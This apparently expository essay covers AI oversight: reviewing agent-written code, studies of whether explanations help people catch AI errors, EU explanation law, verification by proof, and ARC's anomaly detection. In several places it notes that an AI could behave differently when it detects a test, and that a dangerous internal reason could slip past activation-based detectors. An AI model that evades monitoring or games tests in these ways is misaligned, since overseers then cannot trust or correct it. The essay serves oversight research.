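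The developers also took shortcuts when they reviewed code. Some treated the agreed plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd. The developers tended to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects, where they were least able to catch its mistakes. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit".

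Another developer still approved every line, because colleagues in meetings make decisions that rely on someone knowing exactly how the code works. Tests may be enough to judge whether the code works, but they don't prepare anyone to answer questions about it.

*When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) reports a possible compromise called "operational explainability". Nobody has read every line of the code, but people can use logs, diagrams and simplified views of it to diagnose the system and reconstruct what it did when they need to. At the bank, this would mean keeping enough records and tools to work out why the network refused someone if she complains, without asking an officer to study every decision.

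This saves a lot of reading, but the explanation comes only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed. How much that matters depends on the stakes. One practitioner whom Stolze and Strässle interviewed said that a short-lived prototype may not require any developer to understand individual lines, while moving a database requires a precise understanding of every statement. Another described a project in which AI-generated changes piled up for several months faster than people could review them. The team eventually had to discard and rebuild a substantial feature.

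The evidence for operational explainability is limited. Stolze and Strässle interviewed only five people, and the one who described the idea is also a co-author. They also surveyed 50 practitioners, eight of whom said responsibility for AI-assisted code had become more diffuse. Neither study measured how many errors people caught. Dhanorkar and colleagues report that the developers they studied mostly gave agents small tasks, which made the results easier to review.

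### What explanations do to people's judgement

Earlier experiments had cast doubt on whether explanations help. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right. In the same year, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of flats with help from a statistical model. People who could see how the model worked were better at predicting its output when it used only a few facts about each flat. But they were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations made no significant difference.

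Researchers have recently tested the fluent explanations that language models write, and many have reported results separately for when the AI is right and when it is wrong, a distinction that is important for oversight. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right (73% of cases) and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

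Average accuracy can hide this harm. A gain of 6.3 points in 73% of cases adds about 4.6 points to the average. Explanations would have to lower accuracy by more than 17 points in the other 27% of cases to cancel that out. So a hospital's average accuracy could rise even though its doctors, who oversee the AI to catch its errors, had become worse at catching them.

Experienced reviewers may have the same problem. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, researchers asked 228 evaluators to assess nearly 50 real submissions to an innovation challenge at MIT. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that AI recommendations to pass or reject a submission improved their decisions when given without explanation, while recommendations with a written rationale made them more likely to comply but didn't improve their decisions.

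*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, preregistered test in which 320 people predicted either whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but their accuracy didn't change significantly. The researchers had expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but it didn't.

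In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose questions that people would struggle to check. They gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. The five groups had 25 people each, and the table gives the share of answers that each group accepted.

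| What people saw with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw an explanation. Those who saw only the answer accepted right answers 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and this gap was at least 15 points with every kind of explanation. Palod and colleagues nonetheless conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. The one-sided argument did raise acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%, but that difference could easily be chance.

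The two-sided explanation is still the most promising for an overseer, since people who saw it accepted wrong answers least often. People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. They were most likely to say that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards, and least likely to say this of the reasoning the AI itself had produced.

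### Whether the reader can check the explanation

In 2024, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld suggested a reason for such disappointing results. According to the summary in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), they argued that AI assistance improves people's decisions only when it makes the AI's recommendation easier to verify. Suppose an AI system classifies 8,633 as not prime. If its explanation is that 89 × 97 = 8,633, anyone can confirm the answer with a short multiplication. An explanation that numbers of this kind are seldom prime wouldn't give the reader a way to check the answer.

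Marusich and colleagues' experiment fits this proposal. People could not have used any explanation to verify whether a stranger had passed a course, so the explanations could do little except make the prediction sound more or less convincing.

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on two kinds of problem. In one, 100 students solved visual puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing. In another, 80 students answered verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each group had 20 students, and each student answered ten questions. The AI was right on six questions and wrong on four. The researchers measured error recovery, which is how often students chose the right answer when the AI was wrong.

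| Problem | What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Stated probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Verbal logic | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Verbal logic | AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Verbal logic | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
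| Verbal logic | Stated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In the visual puzzles, each group had 80 chances to correct the AI. Students who saw explanations corrected it 13 times, and students who saw the AI's probabilities for each possible answer corrected it 30 times. This is evidence that fluent explanations hide errors, but it is weaker than the first version of the paper reported. That version described the differences in recovery among the groups as highly significant, but it gave the same test result for recovery as for overall accuracy, which suggests a mistake. The revised version, which has a new title, gives a p-value of .055 for recovery, just above the usual limit of .05. This means that differences this large would arise about 5.5% of the time if the kind of support made no difference. The result may well be real, but a larger study would have to confirm it.

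Explanations did much better with verbal logic, where students who saw them had the highest rates of both agreement and recovery. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument is easier to compare with a written question than with a grid of shapes. This fits Fok and Weld's proposal, but the experiments weren't designed to test it. The two tasks also used different AI models, and in the logic questions the AI often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer, which made the probabilities less useful. The revised paper still gives identical test results for recovery and accuracy on the logic questions, so the reported significance of the recovery result may be unreliable.

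### When people have the evidence in front of them

Readers can check many claims if given the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. On the same screen, participants could read two documents on which the AI had based its verdict. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and others saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

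People used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence enabled people to judge the AI well. This is plausible, but everyone in the experiment had the evidence, so there was no comparison with people who lacked it.

Explanations did make people less likely to check all the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Some readers evidently relied on the explanation instead of the documents. This didn't lead them to accept significantly more wrong verdicts in this experiment, and some people said the explanations helped them spot errors in the AI's logic. An overseer who reads hundreds of summaries a day might be less inclined to open the documents, and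 skipping them might do more harm.

To check an AI system's answer, people need something besides the system's own defence of it. Walsh describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to validate GPT-4's answers during a problem-solving task. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely the model defended its answers. This gave the consultants plenty of further explanation but no independent test. Critiques of an answer can be more useful than defences of it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2022 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, in which critiques written by a model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. A critique makes checking easier because it directs the reader to a particular place where the answer might be wrong.

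A confidence score gives people no argument to check, but it can help them notice when an AI may be wrong. *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports that people learned to correct for an AI's misleading scores, even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. They had to compare the scores with the AI's results over repeated decisions. A loan officer would find that harder, because he may not learn for years whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether someone he refused would have repaid.

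Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the answers to the visual puzzles would have been under a rule that used the AI's answer when its two most likely answers were far apart in probability, and the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60% for the AI alone and 24.6% for students without help. This is only a benchmark, because they calculated it from answers the students had already given. The result suggests that an overseer can sometimes gain more from knowing which cases to examine than from reading an explanation of every case. But the rule would miss any error that the AI made with high confidence.

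### Judging reasons as well as answers

Most of these experiments tested explanations that sounded plausible, and nobody established whether they were faithful. So the results don't rule out that faithful explanations would work better.

However, faithfulness alone is unlikely to be enough. The display in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiment was as faithful as an explanation can be, but it made people worse at correcting large mistakes.

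The experiments also score people only on whether the final answer is correct. This leaves out an important part of judging a prediction, which is deciding whether the reasons for it are acceptable. Suppose the bank's network predicts that an applicant will miss payments, and she would in fact have missed them, but the network relied on her postcode. The officer should accept the prediction by the experiments' standard, but reject it under the bank's rule against penalising applicants for where they live. To apply that rule, he has to know something about the network's reasons, which the applicant's later payments wouldn't reveal.

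An examiner could find this fault without an explanation by changing the postcodes in a thousand files, running the network again and counting how many decisions changed. But she would first have to suspect that postcodes mattered. A faithful explanation could lead her to suspect this, and she could then confirm it with the test, without having to trust the explanation.

### Explanations owed to the people affected

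Experiments on reliance are little help in working out what the refused applicant needs, because she isn't trying to improve the bank's accuracy. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people in the applicant's position have a moral right to an explanation.

Vredenburgh bases the right on an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to further them within an institution. This ability concerns both future and past decisions. Someone who knows the rules for getting a loan can plan to meet them, and someone who knows why the bank refused her can point out a mistake or object that the rule is unfair. The argument applies most strongly to institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them.

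An applicant may be the only person who can spot that the bank has recorded her income wrongly or confused her with someone else of the same name, and she can do so only if she learns which facts the bank used. Expert auditors have more time and training, but they may not know about such errors. Because they can compare thousands of decisions, they are better placed to find unfair patterns that no single applicant could see. Explanations to applicants and expert audits therefore work best together.

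A stronger objection is that explanations can have drawbacks. If the bank had to use a simpler, less accurate model to explain its decisions, it might refuse some people who would have repaid. Explanations might also make its system easier to game. These drawbacks may limit how much the bank should disclose, but they are a weak reason to disclose nothing, since an applicant can contest a wrong income figure without learning every parameter.

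### What a bare formula leaves out

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" (Article 15). In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check found that she wasn't creditworthy. She wanted to know how the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had reached that result.

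The court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation would be concise and intelligible enough. The court linked this requirement to the GDPR's right to contest an automated decision, which she could hardly use if she didn't understand how the agency had reached the decision.

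The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Suppose the bank calculates risk as 0.3 + 0.5 × debt − 0.2 × income, and refuses anyone who scores above 0.6. An applicant with debt of 0.9 and income of 0.4 has a score of

0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.67.

With debt of 0.76 and the same income, her score would have been exactly 0.6, and she would have got the loan. If the bank tells her "You would have qualified with about 16% less debt", she knows what to change and can notice if it has overstated her debts. The formula contains the same information, but she would have to work it out herself, and for a large neural network she couldn't.

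Such a statement can also be true but misleading. If the bank's network also relies on postcodes, the applicant might have qualified with the same debt at a different address. A bank that mentions only the debt hides the fact she would most want to contest. The words "actually applied" should help prevent this. In effect, the court asked for an explanation that is faithful and that an ordinary person can understand. It didn't say how a company should provide one if the reasons for its network's decision have no simple description, but it didn't accept complexity as an excuse.

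Under the ruling, a company that says an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access in such cases. An expert can therefore examine details that the applicant doesn't receive, which helps check whether the simpler explanation is accurate.

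### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act contains separate duties for the different readers of an explanation. These duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including most systems that judge whether individuals are creditworthy.

| Article | Who benefits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The organisation using the system | Enough transparency to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately, with instructions that cover its accuracy and known risks |
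| 14 | The people overseeing the system | A design that lets them understand its abilities and limits, spot malfunctions, override its output and stop it |
| 86 | The person affected by a decision | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |

Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires anyone to understand every parameter. Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The experiments suggest that a bank that tries to comply by adding a persuasive explanation to every decision could make this bias worse. The bank would do better to measure how often its officers catch errors planted in test files, with and without the explanations.

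Article 86 covers some people whom the GDPR might miss. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, though the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a significant decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final decision. The person affected must believe that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

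All three articles were originally due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone Articles 13 and 14 until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the European Commission's proposal did not delay, so formally it still applies from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in the postponed chapter. An applicant who wants an explanation before December 2027 therefore has a stronger legal basis under the GDPR.

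## Oversight that does not depend on human understanding

Doctors have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for more than half a century, although nobody is certain why it works. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that hospitals should treat AI systems similarly, testing them thoroughly but not insisting on an explanation of how they work. If he is right, people could oversee at least some AI systems without understanding them. Computer-checked proofs, and programs that inspect a network without putting what they find into words, might make this possible for systems that testing alone can't cover.

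### Judging a system by its results

London pointed out that doctors often learn that a treatment works long before anyone learns how. They used aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before researchers worked out its mechanism. Convincing theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved them wrong. As Grote (2023) summarises the argument, medical AI should face the same tests as other treatments, preferably randomised trials, and a system that passes them doesn't also need to be transparent.

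London didn't think success at one task justified using a system for another. One of his examples is a network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The rating was accurate because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. It could help predict who would die under normal care, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care would endanger asthmatic patients. London proposed approving each system only for the exact task on which it had passed its tests.

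A related view, computational reliabilism, also bases trust on evidence from outside the algorithm. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), this evidence includes validation methods, performance measures, and the expertise and research culture of the people who build and maintain the algorithm. Grote considers the approach promising but too vague, because its supporters haven't specified how accurate or robust a medical system has to be.

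Knowing that a system is reliable on average may not be enough to decide a particular case. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers what a doctor should do when her diagnosis differs from a model's. She could defer to whichever is more reliable, but most experts aren't willing to say the models are better overall. Even a model that is right more often than she is may be wrong about this patient.

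In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on the subject and found no consensus. They conclude that doctors can responsibly use an unexplained AI tool as one source of information among several. They note that doctors already follow clinical guidelines even though about half of the recommendations lack direct evidence. But they reject black boxes that make decisions on their own, partly because fair procedures require more than accuracy.

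### When conditions change

Grote's main objection to London is that the results of a drug trial carry over to other hospitals better than the results of a trial of an AI system. A drug usually has similar effects on similar patients, whereas a network's performance can drop sharply in another hospital in the same city. He cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists in development but couldn't grade many images taken in poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand.

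Blackman and Veerapen reply that this is a problem with the training data, and that explaining individual outputs wouldn't solve it. If developers publish what data they used, a doctor can check whether her patient resembles the people in it. An explanation also wouldn't guarantee that the system works in new conditions, since a wrong answer can come with a sensible-sounding explanation.

This works only for differences that somebody thinks to check. A doctor would probably compare her patient's age and ethnicity with the data, but she might not think of the lighting. The bank could test its credit network on every application in its files and never discover that it relied on postcodes. Paul Christiano, who now runs ARC, makes the general point in *Returning to ARC* that as long as people don't understand why a network works, they don't know which changes in its inputs would stop it from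 working.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those in the tests. It means little if the system can detect tests and behaves differently in them.

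### Proofs that nobody has to understand

A proof can cover cases that no test will reach. For example, the short proof that the two-unit distance network outputs zero only for equal inputs covers infinitely many pairs of numbers. A person can follow that proof, but a computer can also check proofs that no person has followed.

Lean is a computer language for writing such proofs. Every statement in it has an exact meaning, and a checking program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. For example, if a proof has established A and that A implies B, the rules allow B as the next step. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone finds it enlightening.

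OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) presented an AI-generated solution to a problem that had been open for roughly 90 years. The proof shows that a smooth solution to the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, forming a singularity. OpenAI released both a written proof and a formal version that Lean can check. Someone who trusts the Lean check can know that the formal theorem is true without understanding the argument for it.

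But someone still has to make sure that the formal version means what people think it means. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that AI systems often mistranslate ordinary mathematical writing into Lean, and that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written one. If he is right, Lean checked a different argument from the one people read, so the written proof is an unfaithful explanation of why the theorem is true. The mismatch wouldn't make the formal theorem false.

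Hansen also proves that no general method can reliably resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose. He uses a scale that counts how many limits a computation needs. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, needs one. A computer can keep running the program, answering "no" until the program stops and "yes" afterward. The answer is eventually right, though nobody may know when. Resolving ambiguities in general can't be done with any finite number of limits. The result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent mathematicians from carefully checking one particular statement. A theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so checking the statement and its definitions takes much less work than understanding the whole argument.

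### Whether correctness was the goal

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that AI can now solve major open problems, but describes solving problems as only "a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem almost always brought new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually taught to students. The medallists fear that large numbers of AI solutions could bypass this process.

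Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks that what counts as understanding changes over time. Mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested, and the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He therefore thinks that building on machine-checked proofs would add to what mathematicians can do.

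The medallists' objection is weaker for many kinds of oversight. An engineer who needs to know that a network will never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close can rely on a proof that she doesn't understand. But a proof establishes only the property that someone chose to prove. An overseer who has to decide what to check next, or what to do in a case the proof doesn't cover, may need the kind of understanding the medallists want to preserve.

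### Good conduct has no exact specification

The bank's rule against penalising applicants for where they live shows why proofs are harder to use outside mathematics. A programmer might express the rule as "changing the postcode never changes the score". A computer could then prove that the network satisfies this condition. But the network might still infer an applicant's district from her employer or the branch she uses and penalise her for it, which would break the bank's rule even though the proof was correct.

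A stricter condition could ban those clues too, but an employer's name may also contain legitimate information about job security. Someone has to decide how much of that information the network may use. The problem is much worse for a general-purpose AI agent, which might have to be honest, respect people's wishes and avoid doing harm in situations nobody has listed. ARC lists a mathematical definition of good behaviour among the things its plan requires, but one of its researchers acknowledges that ARC has spent very little time on it recently.

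### Flagging unusual reasons without naming them

An overseer might not need a full definition of good behaviour if she could detect when a system acts for an unusual reason. Christiano proposed this approach in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge). His example is a network that predicts what the camera in a diamond's vault will show. The overseer would try to check only whether the network is predicting a picture of the diamond for the normal reason, without translating the network's concepts into human terms.

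The owners first collect trusted cases, in which they are sure nobody has tampered with the camera. They then use a program to find the parts of the network that account for its predictions in those cases. When a new case comes in, the program checks whether the same parts account for the prediction, and flags the case if they don't.

Suppose a much simplified network has two parts, A and B. A switches on when the diamond will stay in place, and B switches on when a thief will take it and fake the view. The network predicts a picture of the diamond if either part is on. B is never on in the trusted cases, so the owners learn only about A.

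| Case | Part A | Part B | Predicted picture | Does A account for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays put | On | Off | Diamond | Yes |
| Thief takes it in plain view | Off | Off | Empty stand | Yes |
| Thief takes it and fakes the view | Off | On | Diamond | No, so the program flags it |

The check doesn't depend on what A stands for, so the owners could change its label from "diamond in place" to "part 4,071" and get the same results. They also don't need any examples of tampering, which matters because a thief might use a method they have never imagined.

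Real networks aren't divided so neatly, so many detectors use the statistics of activations. Take two activations in the bank's network, x and y, measured as the number of standard deviations from their averages. Suppose that in trusted cases they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. One standard measure of how unusual a pair is, written d², is

d² = (x² − 2 × 0.9xy + y²) / (1 − 0.9²).

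If activations x and y are both one standard deviation above average, d² is about 1.05, which is ordinary. If x is one standard deviation above average and y is one below, d² is 20. Neither value is unusual by itself, but the combination is, so a detector could flag the case without anyone knowing what x or y represents.

### How well the detectors work

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested this approach on language models it had trained to answer accurately when a question began with the name Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with Bob. The rule sometimes gave the right answer. A detector had to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart without labelled examples of both. A simple technique achieved an average AUROC of 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5.

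When EleutherAI gave Llama 3.1 8B the same training as the original model, Mistral 7B, detection worked much less well on Llama than on Mistral, except on arithmetic. Llama had learned Bob's rule, though somewhat less strongly, but its activations for Alice and Bob were closer together and so harder to distinguish. A dangerous reason could escape a detector in the same way if it produced activations close to the normal ones.

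EleutherAI's researchers also developed methods meant to follow the mechanism behind an answer more closely, but none consistently outperformed methods that only looked at activations (*Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*). A later paper from the same group, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), also reported inconsistent results. These detectors can give useful warnings, but so far they mostly measure whether a network's activations look unusual, which is only a rough guide to why it gave an answer.

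### When the unusual reason is a good one

Even a perfect detector could cause problems. The diamond might look safe because nobody tried to steal it, because the AI system stopped a thief, or because a thief faked the view. If the trusted cases include no attempted robberies, the detector would flag a clever new defence as well as a faked view. The owners would then have to reject some of the system's best ideas or examine each one themselves.

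Christiano suggests using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the defence works, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is still there. A thief who takes the diamond has to fake each reading separately. So a detector could check whether the two readings agree because they share the same cause as in the trusted cases. That would let it accept the new defence and still flag the theft. He thought this looked plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but ARC had mostly set it aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

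The owners also have to allow for some tampering in their trusted cases. Suppose they are confident that at most 1% of those cases involve tampering. The detector finds three mechanisms behind the normal pictures, responsible for 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% of the cases. Only the rarest could be tampering, because either of the others would exceed the 1% limit. The detector should therefore accept new cases that depend on either of the common mechanisms and flag those that depend only on the rarest. But if a network's normal behaviour came from a huge number of equally rare mechanisms, the detector couldn't distinguish any one of them from tampering.

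### Learning what a person would believe

A more basic objection is that the network's normal reason might not be the one the owners want. The parts that account for the trusted cases might track what a person watching the video would believe, as the human simulator does. Those parts would then respond normally to a fake that fools people, and the detector would miss the theft.

Researchers who work on anomaly detection accept that this is a serious difficulty. They think the method needs something more, possibly interpretability, for cases that people can't judge even with help from AI. But they point out that it can still help with cases that people could judge given enough effort. The bank, for example, might be able to audit 5,000 loan decisions thoroughly but not five million. If those 5,000 cover most ordinary situations, it becomes practical to flag every decision made in a way the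 detector hasn't seen before. The detector would then extend careful human judgement to many more cases without replacing it.

### Explanations that no person has to read

Anomaly detection needs some account of why a network normally behaves as it does, and ARC hopes to provide one with *heuristic explanations*. These are mathematical accounts that a computer can find, use and revise without anyone understanding them. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes them as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal proof.

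Researchers have proved how accurate a small network must be at picking the largest of several numbers. Checking every possible input gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof very long, while a very short proof can show only that the network is at least 0% accurate. Between these extremes, proofs that use more of the network's structure can be shorter without losing as much precision, so understanding the network better allows a better proof.

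ARC doesn't expect proofs to work for large networks, because a proof has to allow for every way the parts might interact, including interactions that have no real effect. Proving that something has no hidden pattern is often very hard. For example, nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π. Yet most people would estimate that about one digit in ten is a 0, because they know of no reason for 0 to be more or less common than the other digits.

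A heuristic explanation gives a best estimate based on the patterns found so far, on the assumption that there are no others. The estimate can change when someone finds another pattern, whereas a proof has to hold whatever anyone discovers later. When ARC's researchers wrote a heuristic explanation for the small network, the explanation's estimates of its accuracy were much closer to the true figure than the guarantees in the proofs were.

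### Measuring an explanation in bits

ARC measures the quality of a heuristic explanation by how much surprise remains once the explanation is available. It adds two quantities, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation itself grows with the number of details it must specify. The remaining surprise measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be given only those details. This is close to Dennett's comparison between copying a picture dot by dot and stating a rule with its exceptions.

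ARC's example is a circuit of simple gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses a value. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half, which use the same eight inputs and have seven AND or OR gates each. A final OR gate combines their outputs. The task is to explain why the circuit outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs, even though its gates look randomly chosen.

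Eight inputs have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. Without any explanation, TRUE and FALSE outputs seem equally likely for each combination. Getting TRUE every time therefore carries 256 bits of surprise, the same as 256 coin tosses that all come up heads.

A simple start is to notice that the last gate is an OR. It takes 1 bit to specify this, since the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE is now less surprising. The total is

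1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. At each pair of matching inputs, exactly one of the circuit's two halves has a NOT gate. In all later layers, both halves have NOT gates in the same places. Corresponding values in the two halves therefore start as opposites, with a correlation of −1, and still tend to be opposites in later layers. If the AND and OR gates were random, this correlation would halve at each layer, to −0.5, then −0.25, and finally −0.125 at the last OR gate.

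Two random, independent inputs to that gate would both be FALSE a quarter of the time. The correlation of −0.125 reduces this to 0.21875, so the gate outputs TRUE with probability 0.78125. Specifying the pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair of places where a NOT gate could be, plus the 1 bit for the final OR. The total is

16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.

That is hardly an improvement. The last pattern is that the bottom half has an OR gate wherever the top half has an AND gate, and vice versa. By De Morgan's law, "not A or not B" means the same as "not both A and B", so together the patterns make the bottom half always output the opposite of the top half. One of the two outputs is therefore always TRUE, which makes the final OR gate always output TRUE. Specifying the seven pairs of gates adds 7 bits, and no surprise remains.

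| What the explanation includes | Bits to specify it | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The final OR gate and the NOT pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All the patterns | 23 | 0 | 23 |

There is no reason to expect a better explanation than 23 bits. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random, built the bottom half as its opposite, and joined them with an OR gate, so any other pattern would be accidental.

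The method does not require an explanation to be a proof or to be understandable to people, although the best explanation in this case is both. A computer could store the 23 bits as a list of settings and use them to predict the output without using the concept of an opposite. ARC hopes to find explanations of large networks in a similar way, by using gradient descent to search for settings that reduce total surprise. However, a search that kept only large improvements could have discarded the NOT pattern, which reduced the total by less than a tenth of a bit, before finding the pattern that made it useful.

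### How far ARC has got

By 2026, ARC was concentrating on estimating how networks behave without extrapolating from examples. Suppose someone wants to know whether numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. She scores each number +1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd, and wants the average score. She checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 with even counts and 480 with odd counts, for a total score of 40.

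Ordinary sampling would give an average of 40 divided by 1,000, or 0.04, on the assumption that the numbers she hasn't checked are like the ones she has. In the kind of estimate ARC wants, the unchecked numbers are taken to average zero unless there is a known reason to think otherwise, so the average would be 40 divided by 2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The true average is very close to zero. Under this approach, a network's good behaviour in tests wouldn't count as evidence about how it behaves elsewhere. That could matter if a system behaved well only when it recognised a test.

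ARC's estimators instead work through the network's calculation, tracking the likely spread of values at each layer. In the distance network, for example, if the inputs are independent and standard normal, x₁ − x₂ is also normal, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of √2. Passing it through relu gives an average of 1/√π, about 0.564. The other unit has the same average, and the two add up to the network's average output of about 1.13.

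ARC's best algorithm beats sampling on larger networks with randomly chosen weights. But trained networks aren't random, and their interesting behaviour comes from the structure that training adds. ARC plans to record that structure as it forms, though the researcher who describes this work says ARC hasn't yet fully understood even one non-trivial example of how to find and use such structure.

Anomaly detection is further behind. The same researcher, speaking only for himself, says that nobody has turned the idea of a "wrong reason" into a precise mathematical conjecture, and that the work is mostly on hold while ARC studies why networks perform well at all. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic.

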